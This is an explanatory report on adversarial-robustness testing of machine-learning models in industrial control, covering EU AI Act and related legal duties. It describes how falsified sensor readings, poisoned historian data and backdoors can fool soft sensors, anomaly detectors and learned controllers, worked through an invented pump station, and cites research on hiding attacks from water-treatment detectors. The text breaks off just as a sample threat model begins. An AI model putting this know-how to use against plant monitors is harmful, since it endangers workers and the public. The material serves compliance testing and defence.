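# Adversarial-robustness testing as a compliance requirement for AI in industrial control

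## How AI enters plant control and what an adversarial test does

Adversarial-robustness testing means attacking a machine-learning model to find out whether someone could make it fail by falsifying its inputs or training data. The practice developed around spam filters and image classifiers and now extends to industrial control systems, which are the sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory software that run a physical process such as a refinery, a power grid or a water works. A wrong output in such a system can leave a pump running when it should stop. Whether a manufacturer or operator has a legal duty to test depends largely on the job the model does in the plant.

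### From the sensor to the safety system

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in a pipe, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operator wants, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) carries out the command, the pressure changes, and the sensor measures again. NIST, the US standards institute, gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a standard reference for these terms. It began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). One loop's measurement may determine the set point of a loop below it, so a false value in an upper loop can affect lower ones even when every controller works correctly.

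The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer located close to the equipment. Supervisory software above it collects measurements, shows them to operators, sends set points down to the controller and stores the history in a database called the historian. This software is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the equipment is dispersed, as in a pipeline. Within a single site, it is usually a distributed control system. Engineers train many plant models on the historian's records.

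The operator's screen and the controller can have different values for the same reading. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes attack scenarios, modelled on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, in which the supervisory records keep harmless-looking values while the control-level records hold the attacker's values. A tester therefore has to find out which copy of a reading the model receives.

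Plants that can hurt people often have one more layer, the safety instrumented system. Its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit, and it has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. Engineers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from normal control so that a failure in one would not disable the other. NIST notes that some newer products combine the two, though the safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. The separation matters a lot to a tester because a separate shutdown system may still work when false data fools the model, while one that shares a sensor with the model may act on the same falsified reading.

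### Where the learned models sit

Machine learning enters this structure at several points, and for testing it matters a good deal who or what acts on the output.

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a process value from other measurements, typically because the value is slow or expensive to measure directly. Engineers can derive the model from the physics of the process or fit it to historical data. Deep learning on historical data is now the mainstream approach, according to *A Text-Based Knowledge-Embedded Soft Sensing Modeling Approach for General Industrial Process Tasks* (2025). A person decides how to act on an estimate that is only displayed on a screen, but a controller that uses the estimate as a measurement adjusts the valve automatically.

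Anomaly and fault detectors check readings for signs of worn equipment, faults or intruders, but don't control any equipment themselves. In *FEVA-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such detectors, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a first stage prepares the readings, often by cutting them into time windows, a model scores them, and a threshold determines whether the score triggers an alarm. Because recorded attacks are scarce, many detectors are trained only on normal operation and flag departures from it. An attacker can exploit missed alarms to hide an attack in progress, or cause so many false alarms that exhausted operators overlook real ones.

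A set-point optimiser works one level above the control loops. It might compute the furnace temperature that gives the required quality for the least fuel, and pass it down to them as a target. The loops will track that target whether or not it is sensible.

In a learned controller, the model issues the commands. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that improves by trial and reward) had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for almost a year, and that the plant would officially adopt it (Yokogawa, 2023). The companies called this a world first. The algorithm operates two valves, and according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, it has stayed in use.

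A vision model can monitor the space around a robot or a press through cameras and stop the machine when somebody steps in. An attacker can target such a model without touching the plant's network. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes how researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. This result gives no failure rate for a robot cell, but it shows that changes to the physical scene can fool a vision model.

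CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, issued joint guidance with seven partner bodies. It places predictive models mainly in the operational layers of a plant and large language models mainly in its business networks. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, although such control is more or less the purpose of a learned controller. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. Plant testing therefore deals mostly with models that have numerical inputs and outputs.

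### An invented pump station

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A pump feeds a water main. A model estimates the pressure in the main from four sensors, whose readings are x₁ to x₄:

estimate = 0.4·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄

Engineers fitted the model's weights to old records. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate equals the true pressure when all four sensors read correctly. When the estimate reaches 8.0 bar, the controller stops the pump. A relief valve, independent of the model and its sensors, opens at 9.5 bar.

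A weighted sum fails in the same way as larger AI models do, though most people wouldn't picture it as AI. Research on adversarial examples began with very similar models. NIST traces it back to 2004 work on linear spam filters, nine years before two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks.

### What the attacker changes

Suppose the true pressure and the estimate are both 8.4 bar, so the pump should stop. Someone who controls the link between the first sensor and the controller subtracts 1.5 bar from that sensor's reading. The estimate drops by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 bar to 7.8, and the pump keeps running. The altered set of readings is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. Altering a finished model's inputs in this way is called evasion. Whether it works here depends on the sensor, because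 the same subtraction on the fourth sensor would lower the estimate only to 8.25 bar and the pump would stop.

Evasion also works on real detectors, at least in the laboratory. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises work by Zizzo and colleagues, who attacked a neural-network detector on SWaT and could hide physical attacks by falsifying an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. If an intruder edited the historian so that the next fit gave weights adding up to 0.9, the model would estimate a true pressure of 8.4 bar as 7.56 bar even with every live reading correct, and the pump would stop only at about 8.9 bar. A backdoor combines poisoning with evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later reproduces it in the live readings to trigger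 the error.

Tests also differ in what the tester knows. In a white-box test the tester can see the model's internals, which in the pump station are the four weights. In a black-box test the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box test the tester has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. Secrecy protects the invented model poorly, because if the estimate appears on a screen, four trials that each raise one reading by 1 bar reveal all four weights. Larger models take more effort, though NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot query the model that often may train a surrogate model to imitate it, prepare the attack on the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the original.

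Researchers disagree about how much a test attacker should know about the model. Ghosh and colleagues benchmark only in a black-box setting, objecting that many studies give the attacker full access to the model, access that rarely exists outside the laboratory. NIST concedes that this white-box assumption is very strong but defends it as a way to test against worst-case adversaries. NIST's reasoning seems more persuasive for a compliance test, because a tester who works with the maker's consent can ask for the weights, and a black-box search that finds nothing may only have been a poor search. Black-box results are still useful for judging how hard an attack would be for a real intruder.

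Real intruders may also use cruder methods than these. NIST discusses a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### The search, and why chance cannot replace it

The core of an adversarial test fits in one line. Given a model f and true readings x, the tester searches for a change d, within a budget, such that

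f(x + d) is a dangerous output.

In the pump station, d is a list of four numbers, one for each sensor. The budget limits how far the tester may alter the readings, and choosing it well is a separate task. Which outputs are dangerous depends on the true state of the plant. An estimate of 7.8 bar is right when the pressure is 7.8 and dangerous when it is 8.4, so the tester has to record the true values along with the falsified ones. An estimate that is too high may also count as dangerous. Raising the estimate from 7.6 to 8.1 bar stops a pump that should run, which is serious if the main supplies fire hydrants.

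Suppose the budget allows a change of up to 0.5 bar on every sensor. All the weights are positive, so lowering all four readings by the full 0.5 bar gives the lowest estimate. At a true pressure of 8.4 bar, the estimate is then 7.9 and the pump keeps running. For a neural network, the tester computes the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the output's response to a small change in each input. The tester moves the inputs a step in the harmful direction, cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. A single step finds the worst case in a weighted sum because the gradient is the same everywhere, but a neural network's gradient changes with the inputs, so the search can settle on a failure that is not the worst one or miss every failure.

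Random-fault testing measures something else, namely how often chance produces a failure. Let each of the four readings be wrong independently, by any amount between 0.5 bar too low and 0.5 bar too high with equal probability. At 8.4 bar the pump wrongly keeps running only if the weighted errors add up to less than −0.4. The share of all combinations for which this happens is

0.1⁴ / (4! × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 1/576.

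A tester who tries 100 random combinations has an 84% chance of seeing no failure. At a true pressure of 8.45 bar, the share of combinations that cause a failure shrinks to 1 in 9,216. The adversarial test is no harder than before, because lowering all four readings still gives 7.95 bar and the pump still runs.

The gap between chance errors and an attack widens over time. If every new reading brings fresh errors, the controller will almost certainly stop the pump a moment later, but an attacker can keep the false values in place for as long as the access lasts.

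Real faults can also be related. A bad calibration can push several sensors the same way for weeks, and a competent fault test includes such common causes. But the test can still miss an attack, because engineers choose common causes from experience of what breaks, and an attacker's combination may never have occurred before. Redundancy, the usual remedy for faults, has a similar weakness. Two sensors that each fail independently once in a thousand cases fail together once in a million, but an intruder on their shared network can falsify both at once. NIST therefore cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

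Falsified measurements can also disrupt control systems that don't use machine learning. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) credits Mo and Sinopoli with the exact condition under which such measurements can destabilise a control system and still get past a large set of failure detectors. A learned model gives attackers another component to deceive, and its errors are often harder to predict from its design.

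The formula suits false values better than false timing. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* examines attacks on intrusion detectors that change when network observations arrive but leave their values intact, and a budget in bar does not describe these attacks. The formula also covers only the model. If the true pressure is 8.4 bar and the model estimates 7.9, the model has failed, but the main has not burst and the relief valve has not opened. Finding out how far the pressure then rises requires a closed-loop test, because the rise depends on how the pump, main and model interact over time.

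### The order of work

The work begins by defining the scope, which covers the models the plant contains, the model errors that could hurt people or damage property, and the rules that apply. The next step is to write a threat model, a statement of what the assumed attacker wants, knows and can change. This must be done before the tests, because a threat model written afterwards tends to describe an attacker the system has already withstood. The tester then attacks the detectors and controllers within the agreed limits. For some models, a mathematical proof can go further and rule out a stated failure for every change within those limits. A plant trial follows, because laboratory data leave out much of what happens on site. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to start on infrastructure made for testing, then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware in the loop, and only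 then use the production plant. The work ends with a report, which must let others judge the result, and a certificate if a law or a customer requires one.

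## Which plant AI must be tested, and under which law

No European law explicitly requires a manufacturer to test the AI it sells for use in a plant by attacking it. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system (the company that develops it and sells it or puts it into use under its own name) must make it resilient to attackers and test it before it goes into service. These duties do not apply to plants yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to August 2028 for regulated products, and moved machinery largely out of the AI Act.

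### What Articles 15 and 9 require

Article 15(4) covers unintentional errors. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The provider may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its inputs.

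Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures against listed AI-specific attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. In the invented pump station, Article 15(5) covers an intruder who subtracts 1.5 bar from a pressure sensor's reading, while Article 15(4) covers a sensor that drifts by 0.5 bar.

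Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system to find suitable ways of reducing its risks, and to make sure that it works consistently and meets the Act's other technical requirements, including Article 15. The provider must do this before the system reaches the market or goes into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has already set. Annex IV requires the technical file to contain dated and signed test reports.

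### Whether that makes an adversarial test compulsory

The argument that the Act requires adversarial testing combines Articles 9 and 15. Article 15(5) requires resilience against attackers without qualification, and Article 9 requires testing that ensures compliance with Article 15. As the invented pump station example showed, testing a system with random errors reveals very little about its resilience against attackers. On this reading, the Act does not need to name adversarial testing, because no other kind of test can show the resilience that Article 15(5) requires.

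The argument against a testing requirement rests on the words "where appropriate" in Article 15. The article mentions adversarial examples only in a list of attacks against which a provider may need measures, and a measure could be a locked cabinet or a plausibility check on the readings. Article 55 also supports this view. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to conduct and document "adversarial testing", so the legislators knew the term but left it out of the rules for high-risk systems.

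The stricter reading seems better for any model whose inputs an intruder could plausibly reach. "Where appropriate" qualifies the choice of measures, but the sentence that requires resilience has no such qualifier. A provider would also probably have to test the model with adversarial examples before it could decide that measures against them are unnecessary. The lenient reading is more convincing for a model that receives its inputs over dedicated wires in a locked building. A short written analysis might be enough in that case, though it would still have to address poisoned training data.

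No court has ruled on this because the duties don't apply yet. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which may narrow the disagreement but won't bind a court. Even the stricter reading leaves most of the test undefined, because the Act doesn't specify an attack method, a perturbation budget or an acceptable failure rate. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

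### A decision procedure

For a given model in a European plant, the following questions identify the law and the date.

1. Does the model count as an AI system? A neural network does. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition leave out some simple statistical methods, so the pump station's four-weight sum might escape the Act, although a neural network doing the same job would not.
2. Is it a safety component? It is one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A model that meets neither condition usually has no high-risk duties in a plant. The main exception is software that is a regulated product in its own right, which goes on to the next two questions anyway.
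3. Does it belong to a machine? If so, its technical requirements come from the Machinery Regulation, and the AI-specific ones are due by 2 August 2028.
4. Does it belong to another product covered by Annex I, Section A, such as pressure equipment, and does the law on that product require a conformity assessment by an outside body? If so, Articles 9 and 15 apply from 2 August 2028.
5. Will an operator that the state has designated as a critical entity use it in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity? If so, Articles 9 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027.
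6. Did the first unit of the same type and model reach the market before the relevant date? If so, the AI Act's duties start only when its design changes significantly.

The answer to more than one of questions 3 to 5 can be "yes" for the same model. For a system that falls under both Section A and the critical-infrastructure rules, the Omnibus prescribes the conformity assessment of the product law but doesn't specify which date applies. A careful provider would work to the earlier one, because the December 2027 date covers every system that qualifies as critical infrastructure, with no exception for pressure equipment. Machinery in a water works, such as a pump, is a harder case because the overlap rule mentions only Section A.

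For some plant AI, the answer to all three questions is no. A learned controller on a distillation column, like the one Yokogawa runs in Japan, would not count as critical infrastructure in Europe, because chemical production isn't on the list. It could still be high-risk as a safety component of pressure equipment. But if an engineer adds it years later to adjust two valves, and a separate shutdown system is in place, the provider can reasonably argue that it is neither part of the pressure equipment nor a danger to anyone.

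Under the exemption for existing designs, as described in a recital of the Omnibus, a maker that lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, which could matter to municipal waterworks. Companies probably shouldn't count on another postponement, because the legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on the publication of standards (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

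An operator can also become a provider and take on the provider's duties. A water company does so if it trains its own model and puts it into service, or if it buys a forecasting tool that is not high-risk and turns it into a safety component. In the second case, the Omnibus requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly stated that the tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. White-box testing is impossible without that access. The Omnibus also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to have a written agreement on technical access, with an exception for most free and open-source components.

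### What makes a model a safety component

Most disputes will probably concern question 2, and the Omnibus rewrote the definition to reduce them. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. The provider sets that purpose in the manual, the technical documentation and the sales material. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control don't qualify, but a new Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

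The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance for efficient combustion as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, even though the system has no safety purpose. By the same logic, an industrial set-point optimiser that searches for the cheapest furnace temperature can be a safety component if a wrong target could damage the furnace, but not if the control system rejects every target outside a given range and no target within that range is dangerous.

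A wrong output caused by an attacker fits the draft's description of a "failure or malfunctioning" well, although the draft doesn't mention adversarial examples here. Its list of failures includes false negatives, false positives and timing errors, and the causes it lists include external influences. The European Commission adds that the possibility of failure must be more than theoretical, so a provider could object that nobody can reach the sensors. A written threat model would help to decide whether that objection is sound.

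### Critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines also require the operator to be a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which required each member state to identify its essential operators by July 2026. A model that is high-risk at a designated water company therefore falls outside this entry at a small one that the state has not designated. The operator doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation and may just ask for high-risk compliance in the tender. A supplier that sells to many water companies can't always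 know which of them are critical entities, so testing the product once, for the strictest customer, is likely to be simpler than keeping two versions.

Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use here, since a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a preparatory task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale.

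### The Commission's examples

*Critical Infrastructure*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk help site, classifies specific plant systems as high-risk or not high-risk. The table below lists those closest to industrial control.

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in water-pressure monitoring | Yes | Safety component in drinking-water supply |
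| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component in drinking-water supply |
| Anomaly detection supporting decisions on grid stability, load distribution or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
| Anomaly detection in grid data for an operator to check, or for later improvements | No | Only enriches decision-making |
| Warning of an impending power outage | No | One precaution among several |
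| Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines | No | Independent safety systems keep working |
| Patrol robots in heating plants | No | Can detect but not intervene |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |

The invented pump station, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, closely resembles the first row. Its model serves as a pressure sensor for a water main, and a controller acts on its estimate. The provider would do better to treat the model as high-risk than to argue, from the gas-pipeline example, that the relief valve still works independently. The valve protects the main when the estimate is too low, but it does nothing when an attacker raises the estimate and stops a pump that supplies fire hydrants.

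The two grid anomaly detectors are much harder to tell apart. Both look for unusual patterns in data from a working electricity grid and pass the result to a person, so human involvement doesn't separate them. The remaining difference is that the high-risk detector supports live decisions on functions such as shutdown, while the other helps engineers improve the grid later. The draft doesn't keep to this distinction, which would otherwise be workable. The detector outside the scope also covers anomalies that an operator checks while running the grid. The outage warning, also outside the scope, lets the control centre switch loads, which is very close to load distribution.

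The patrol robots raise a similar problem, because the AI Act Service Desk excludes them on the ground that they can only detect. Yet the Commission's own list of safety functions, as McCann FitzGerald summarise it, begins with monitoring and detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, and a pressure sensor also only detects. A provider of an anomaly detector should therefore not rely on its resemblance to one excluded example. It is safer to record which live decisions the alarm feeds into and what happens if it fails to sound. If a missed alarm could leave a dangerous line energised, the new Article 6(1b) points towards a high-risk classification, however the manual describes the detector.

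The AI Act's critical-infrastructure rules exclude cybersecurity monitoring, so they don't require providers to test intrusion detectors, even though these are the models an intruder has most reason to deceive. The exclusion comes from a recital and covers components used solely for cybersecurity. It doesn't extend to regulated products, where the European Commission accepts that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. An intrusion detector not subject to AI Act requirements may still fall under the Cyber Resilience Act as a commercial product, and the NIS2 Directive requires many operators to assess whether their security measures are effective.

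None of these examples is final. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and consulted on it until 23 July. The AI Act Service Desk's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes formal adoption as still to come. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, gives the Commission's target as the end of 2026. The draft also quotes the old definition of a safety component, so the final version will have to reflect the Omnibus.

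Adoption won't make the guidelines law. In the general principles chapter of *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market-surveillance authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, and a provider who departs from an example will need a written reason. The AI Act and the Omnibus bind companies directly. Their recitals help to interpret the articles but create no duties.

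### Pressure equipment and other products, from 2 August 2028

A model can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that European safety law already regulates. Section A of Annex I lists the laws whose products remain fully under the AI Act. The laws most relevant to industrial plants are those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres.

The Commission's draft gives an example of each. One is an AI system that predicts a runaway pressure rise and triggers a shutdown linked to the safety accessories, the devices that protect a vessel from excess pressure. The other monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown before an explosion becomes possible. Both have a safety purpose, so there is no need to assess what would happen if they failed.

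The product must also be one that requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Pressure Equipment Directive divides equipment into four categories by hazard and lets makers assess only the lowest, category I, entirely by themselves, so equipment in category II and above generally meets this condition. Some product laws let a maker skip the third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards. In the European Commission's view, using that option does not affect whether the AI is high-risk.

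Article 15 may not apply in full to all these products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts (detailed rules made under powers that a law gives it) specifying where the AI Act's requirements, including Articles 9 and 15, may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The pressure and explosion directives date from 2014 and contain nothing specific on adversarial examples or poisoned training data, so they probably could not replace Article 15(5). A maker of pressure equipment should still check the delegated acts before designing its test programme.

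### Machinery

A vision model that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell is one of the Commission's clearest examples of a safety component. It was due to fall fully under the AI Act in August 2027, until the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The model can still be high-risk, but only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply to it, mainly the classification rule and an article on real-world testing. Articles 9 and 15 no longer apply to it directly.

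The EU legislators argue for the move on the grounds that two overlapping laws would burden machine makers without making machines safer. In recital 42, they cite the sector's specific nature and the need to simplify the rules for machinery with AI, but insist on a consistent level of protection. To secure that level, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 9 and 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties start for products in Section A.

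*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, in the online commentary section *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That fairly describes the plan, but the outcome is now less certain. If the Omnibus had only postponed the duties, Article 15 would have bound machine makers from August 2028 even if the Commission had done nothing. Now the Commission has to write the requirements, and Parliament or the Council can block them by objecting within two months. The requirements need only "reflect" Article 15, so their wording on attackers may be clearer or vaguer than the original.

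Makers have binding duties in the meantime. The Machinery Directive applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. From that day, control systems must withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Both requirements can cover machine learning, though neither mentions it. Putting a sticker on a worker's jacket to hide that worker from the camera is a malicious attempt in the ordinary sense of the words, and whether it is reasonably foreseeable depends on who can get into the building.

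The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It isn't clear whether a model that the maker trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the maker may be able to assess the vision model without an outside body, but the requirement to withstand malicious attempts still applies.

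A machine maker who wants to test between January 2027 and August 2028 can sensibly either treat the malicious-attempts rule as the legal basis and choose a threat model that fits the machine, or follow Article 15 early. The Omnibus gives the second option some support because, until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, compliance with harmonised standards under the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity with the coming machinery requirements.

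### When the Cyber Resilience Act is enough

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Much plant AI will fall under both this Act and the AI Act. To avoid duplicate work, a product that satisfies one can count as satisfying part of the other. This rule was already in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus added it to Article 42(3) of the AI Act.

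Article 12 has three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Act's requirements for those procedures. The EU declaration of conformity (the manufacturer's formal statement of compliance) must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

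The last condition prevents a maker from relying on conventional security alone. Suppose a maker encrypts the pump station's network and signs its software updates, but never examines how the model responds to false readings. The product may be well secured in the usual sense, but its declaration could hardly demonstrate resilience to adversarial examples. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, makers of high-risk AI should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. The Act also requires effective and regular security tests. A maker who takes this route will probably still end up running much the same attacks, with the results filed under the Cyber Resilience Act instead.

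The presumption covers only the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so a provider still needs separate evidence of accuracy and resilience to ordinary faults. An operator that builds a model purely for its own plant can't use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products made available on the market. The critical-infrastructure duties of the AI Act start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December. A provider who plans to rely on the presumption therefore needs to have its Cyber Resilience Act file ready by 2 December.

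### Rules outside the European Union

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 is not binding. The NSA, the FBI and cyber-security agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand joined it, so it is close to a common position among the agencies of several large industrial countries. It is written mainly for plant operators, while Article 15 is addressed to the companies that make the AI. An operator can use the guidance to decide what to ask a vendor, such as how AI is built into a product and whether the plant can run without the AI.

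The two texts differ most on language models. The agencies warn against letting them make safety decisions, and the AI Act contains no such warning. Under the Act, a provider could lawfully sell a language model as a safety component if the model met the high-risk requirements, including resilience to attackers. The difference may be small in practice, because it would be very hard to show that a model that accepts almost any text resists manipulation well enough to be trusted to shut down a boiler.

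The United States has no general federal law that requires adversarial testing of plant AI. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its AI risk framework are voluntary. Binding rules exist for particular sectors, but they cover AI only as part of a larger system or process. The mandatory reliability standards for the electricity grid, for example, require utilities to assess the vulnerabilities of their more important control systems at least every 15 months. Workplace-safety rules require chemical plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances to analyse their process hazards, and that analysis should include any machine-learning controller that could cause a release. Neither rule specifies adversarial attacks on the model, so a company could comply with both without testing for them.

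In the United Kingdom, similarly, the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for security testing before release, but the binding duties are more general. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to their systems, and health and safety law covers the danger to workers and the public. An inspector could ask a water company how it knows that its pressure model withstands false readings, but would have to base the question on these general duties.

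China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, which cover energy and water among other sectors, require operators to carry out or commission a security test and risk assessment at least once a year. This schedule is more definite than anything in the AI Act, but the regulations are less specific about what a test must cover, since they don't single out poisoned data or adversarial examples. An annual test could examine only the network around the model.

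Nuclear regulators work through licences. In the United States, federal rules require operators of nuclear power plants to protect safety-related digital systems against cyber attacks. The regulator defines the level of threat they must protect against, which gives operators part of their threat model. British operators must convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation with a safety case, a reasoned argument supported by evidence, and have more freedom in how they make it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper published in 2024 by the American, British and Canadian regulators, sets no new requirements. An operator who wanted to put a neural network into a reactor's protection system would still need a regulator's acceptance, and could expect questions about falsified inputs even though no rule explicitly requires adversarial-robustness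 testing.

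## Setting the attacker and the limits of manipulation

The AI Act does not specify the attacker's strength or the perturbation budget, so whoever runs the test has to choose both. These choices largely determine the result. Nearly every model withstands an attacker who can change one reading by 0.01 bar, but an attacker who can set every sensor reading freely will defeat any model that depends on those readings.

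### What a threat model contains

A usable threat model for a plant has entries for the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and patience.

The attacker's goal should be an observable event. For a detector, it is usually a missed alarm or a flood of false ones. A missed alarm harms nobody by itself, so the entry also has to name the attack it would hide, such as an intruder closing a valve. For a soft sensor or a controller, the goal is usually a physical excursion, meaning a pressure, temperature or level leaves its safe range.

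NIST sorts attackers' objectives into availability breakdown (users can't get timely and reliable service), integrity violation (the model produces outputs that suit the attacker) and privacy compromise (the attacker learns about the model or its training data). Missed alarms and false estimates are integrity violations. False alarms fit that class too, although Ghosh and colleagues note that some earlier researchers call them an availability attack. The taxonomy doesn't cover physical consequences, such as a burst main, so the tester has to add them.

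Availability matters more in a plant than in most uses of machine learning. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends the model data that take unusually long to process. This requires only the ability to submit inputs. A website's user would just have to wait, but a controller with a 50-millisecond cycle would have to use an old output or act without one.

The knowledge entry should be more specific than "white-box" or "black-box". An attacker who sees only whether the alarm sounds has a harder task than one who also sees the underlying score, and NIST lists separate families of methods for the two cases. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs to account for the system's defences. A tester who has the model's weights but ignores a plausibility check on the readings has therefore not tested the worst case.

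Keeping data preparation secret deserves little credit as a defence, because an attacker can infer some of it from the detector's output. Suppose a detector returns 97 verdicts for 100 consecutive readings and 197 verdicts for 200. If it adds no padding, it must process four readings at a time and move forward by one, because only that combination fits both counts. Ghosh and colleagues use this calculation to recover the window length of detectors they treat as black boxes.

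NIST divides an attacker's access into six capabilities, most of which have an obvious equivalent in a plant. Control of testing data means falsifying live readings, and control of training data means editing the historian. Control of the model or its source code would usually come through a supplier, for example in a tampered update or an open-source library. Query access could be a login to the detector's test interface. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on an attacker who can insert training records but can't choose their labels, such as the maintenance team's note that a record shows a fault.

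The entry should also state where the falsification happens. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes how Modbus, a 1979 protocol still common in plants, sends messages without encrypting them or checking who sent them. Anyone on such a network can read and change values. Digital signatures would stop those changes, but a compromised sensor can put a valid signature on a false reading.

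A threat model that grants query access should be equally precise about how the attacker gets it. CorrShift, the query-based attack in FEVA-ICS, takes a stretch of recorded data, tries one altered version for each sensor it may change, and keeps the version that causes the most errors. A live detector receives each minute of data only once, so an intruder could run CorrShift only against an offline copy of the detector or by feeding recordings to the live one.

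The attacker's patience is the time available for both preparation and the attack itself. In 2015, according to Malikussaid and Sutiyo, intruders spent months mapping the control networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies and then cut off power to more than 230,000 customers in minutes. A threat model that allows one hour in total would exclude this attack. The time allowed also determines whether the test has to include slow drift, in which the falsification grows over hours.

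For the invented pump station, a threat model could be as short as this:

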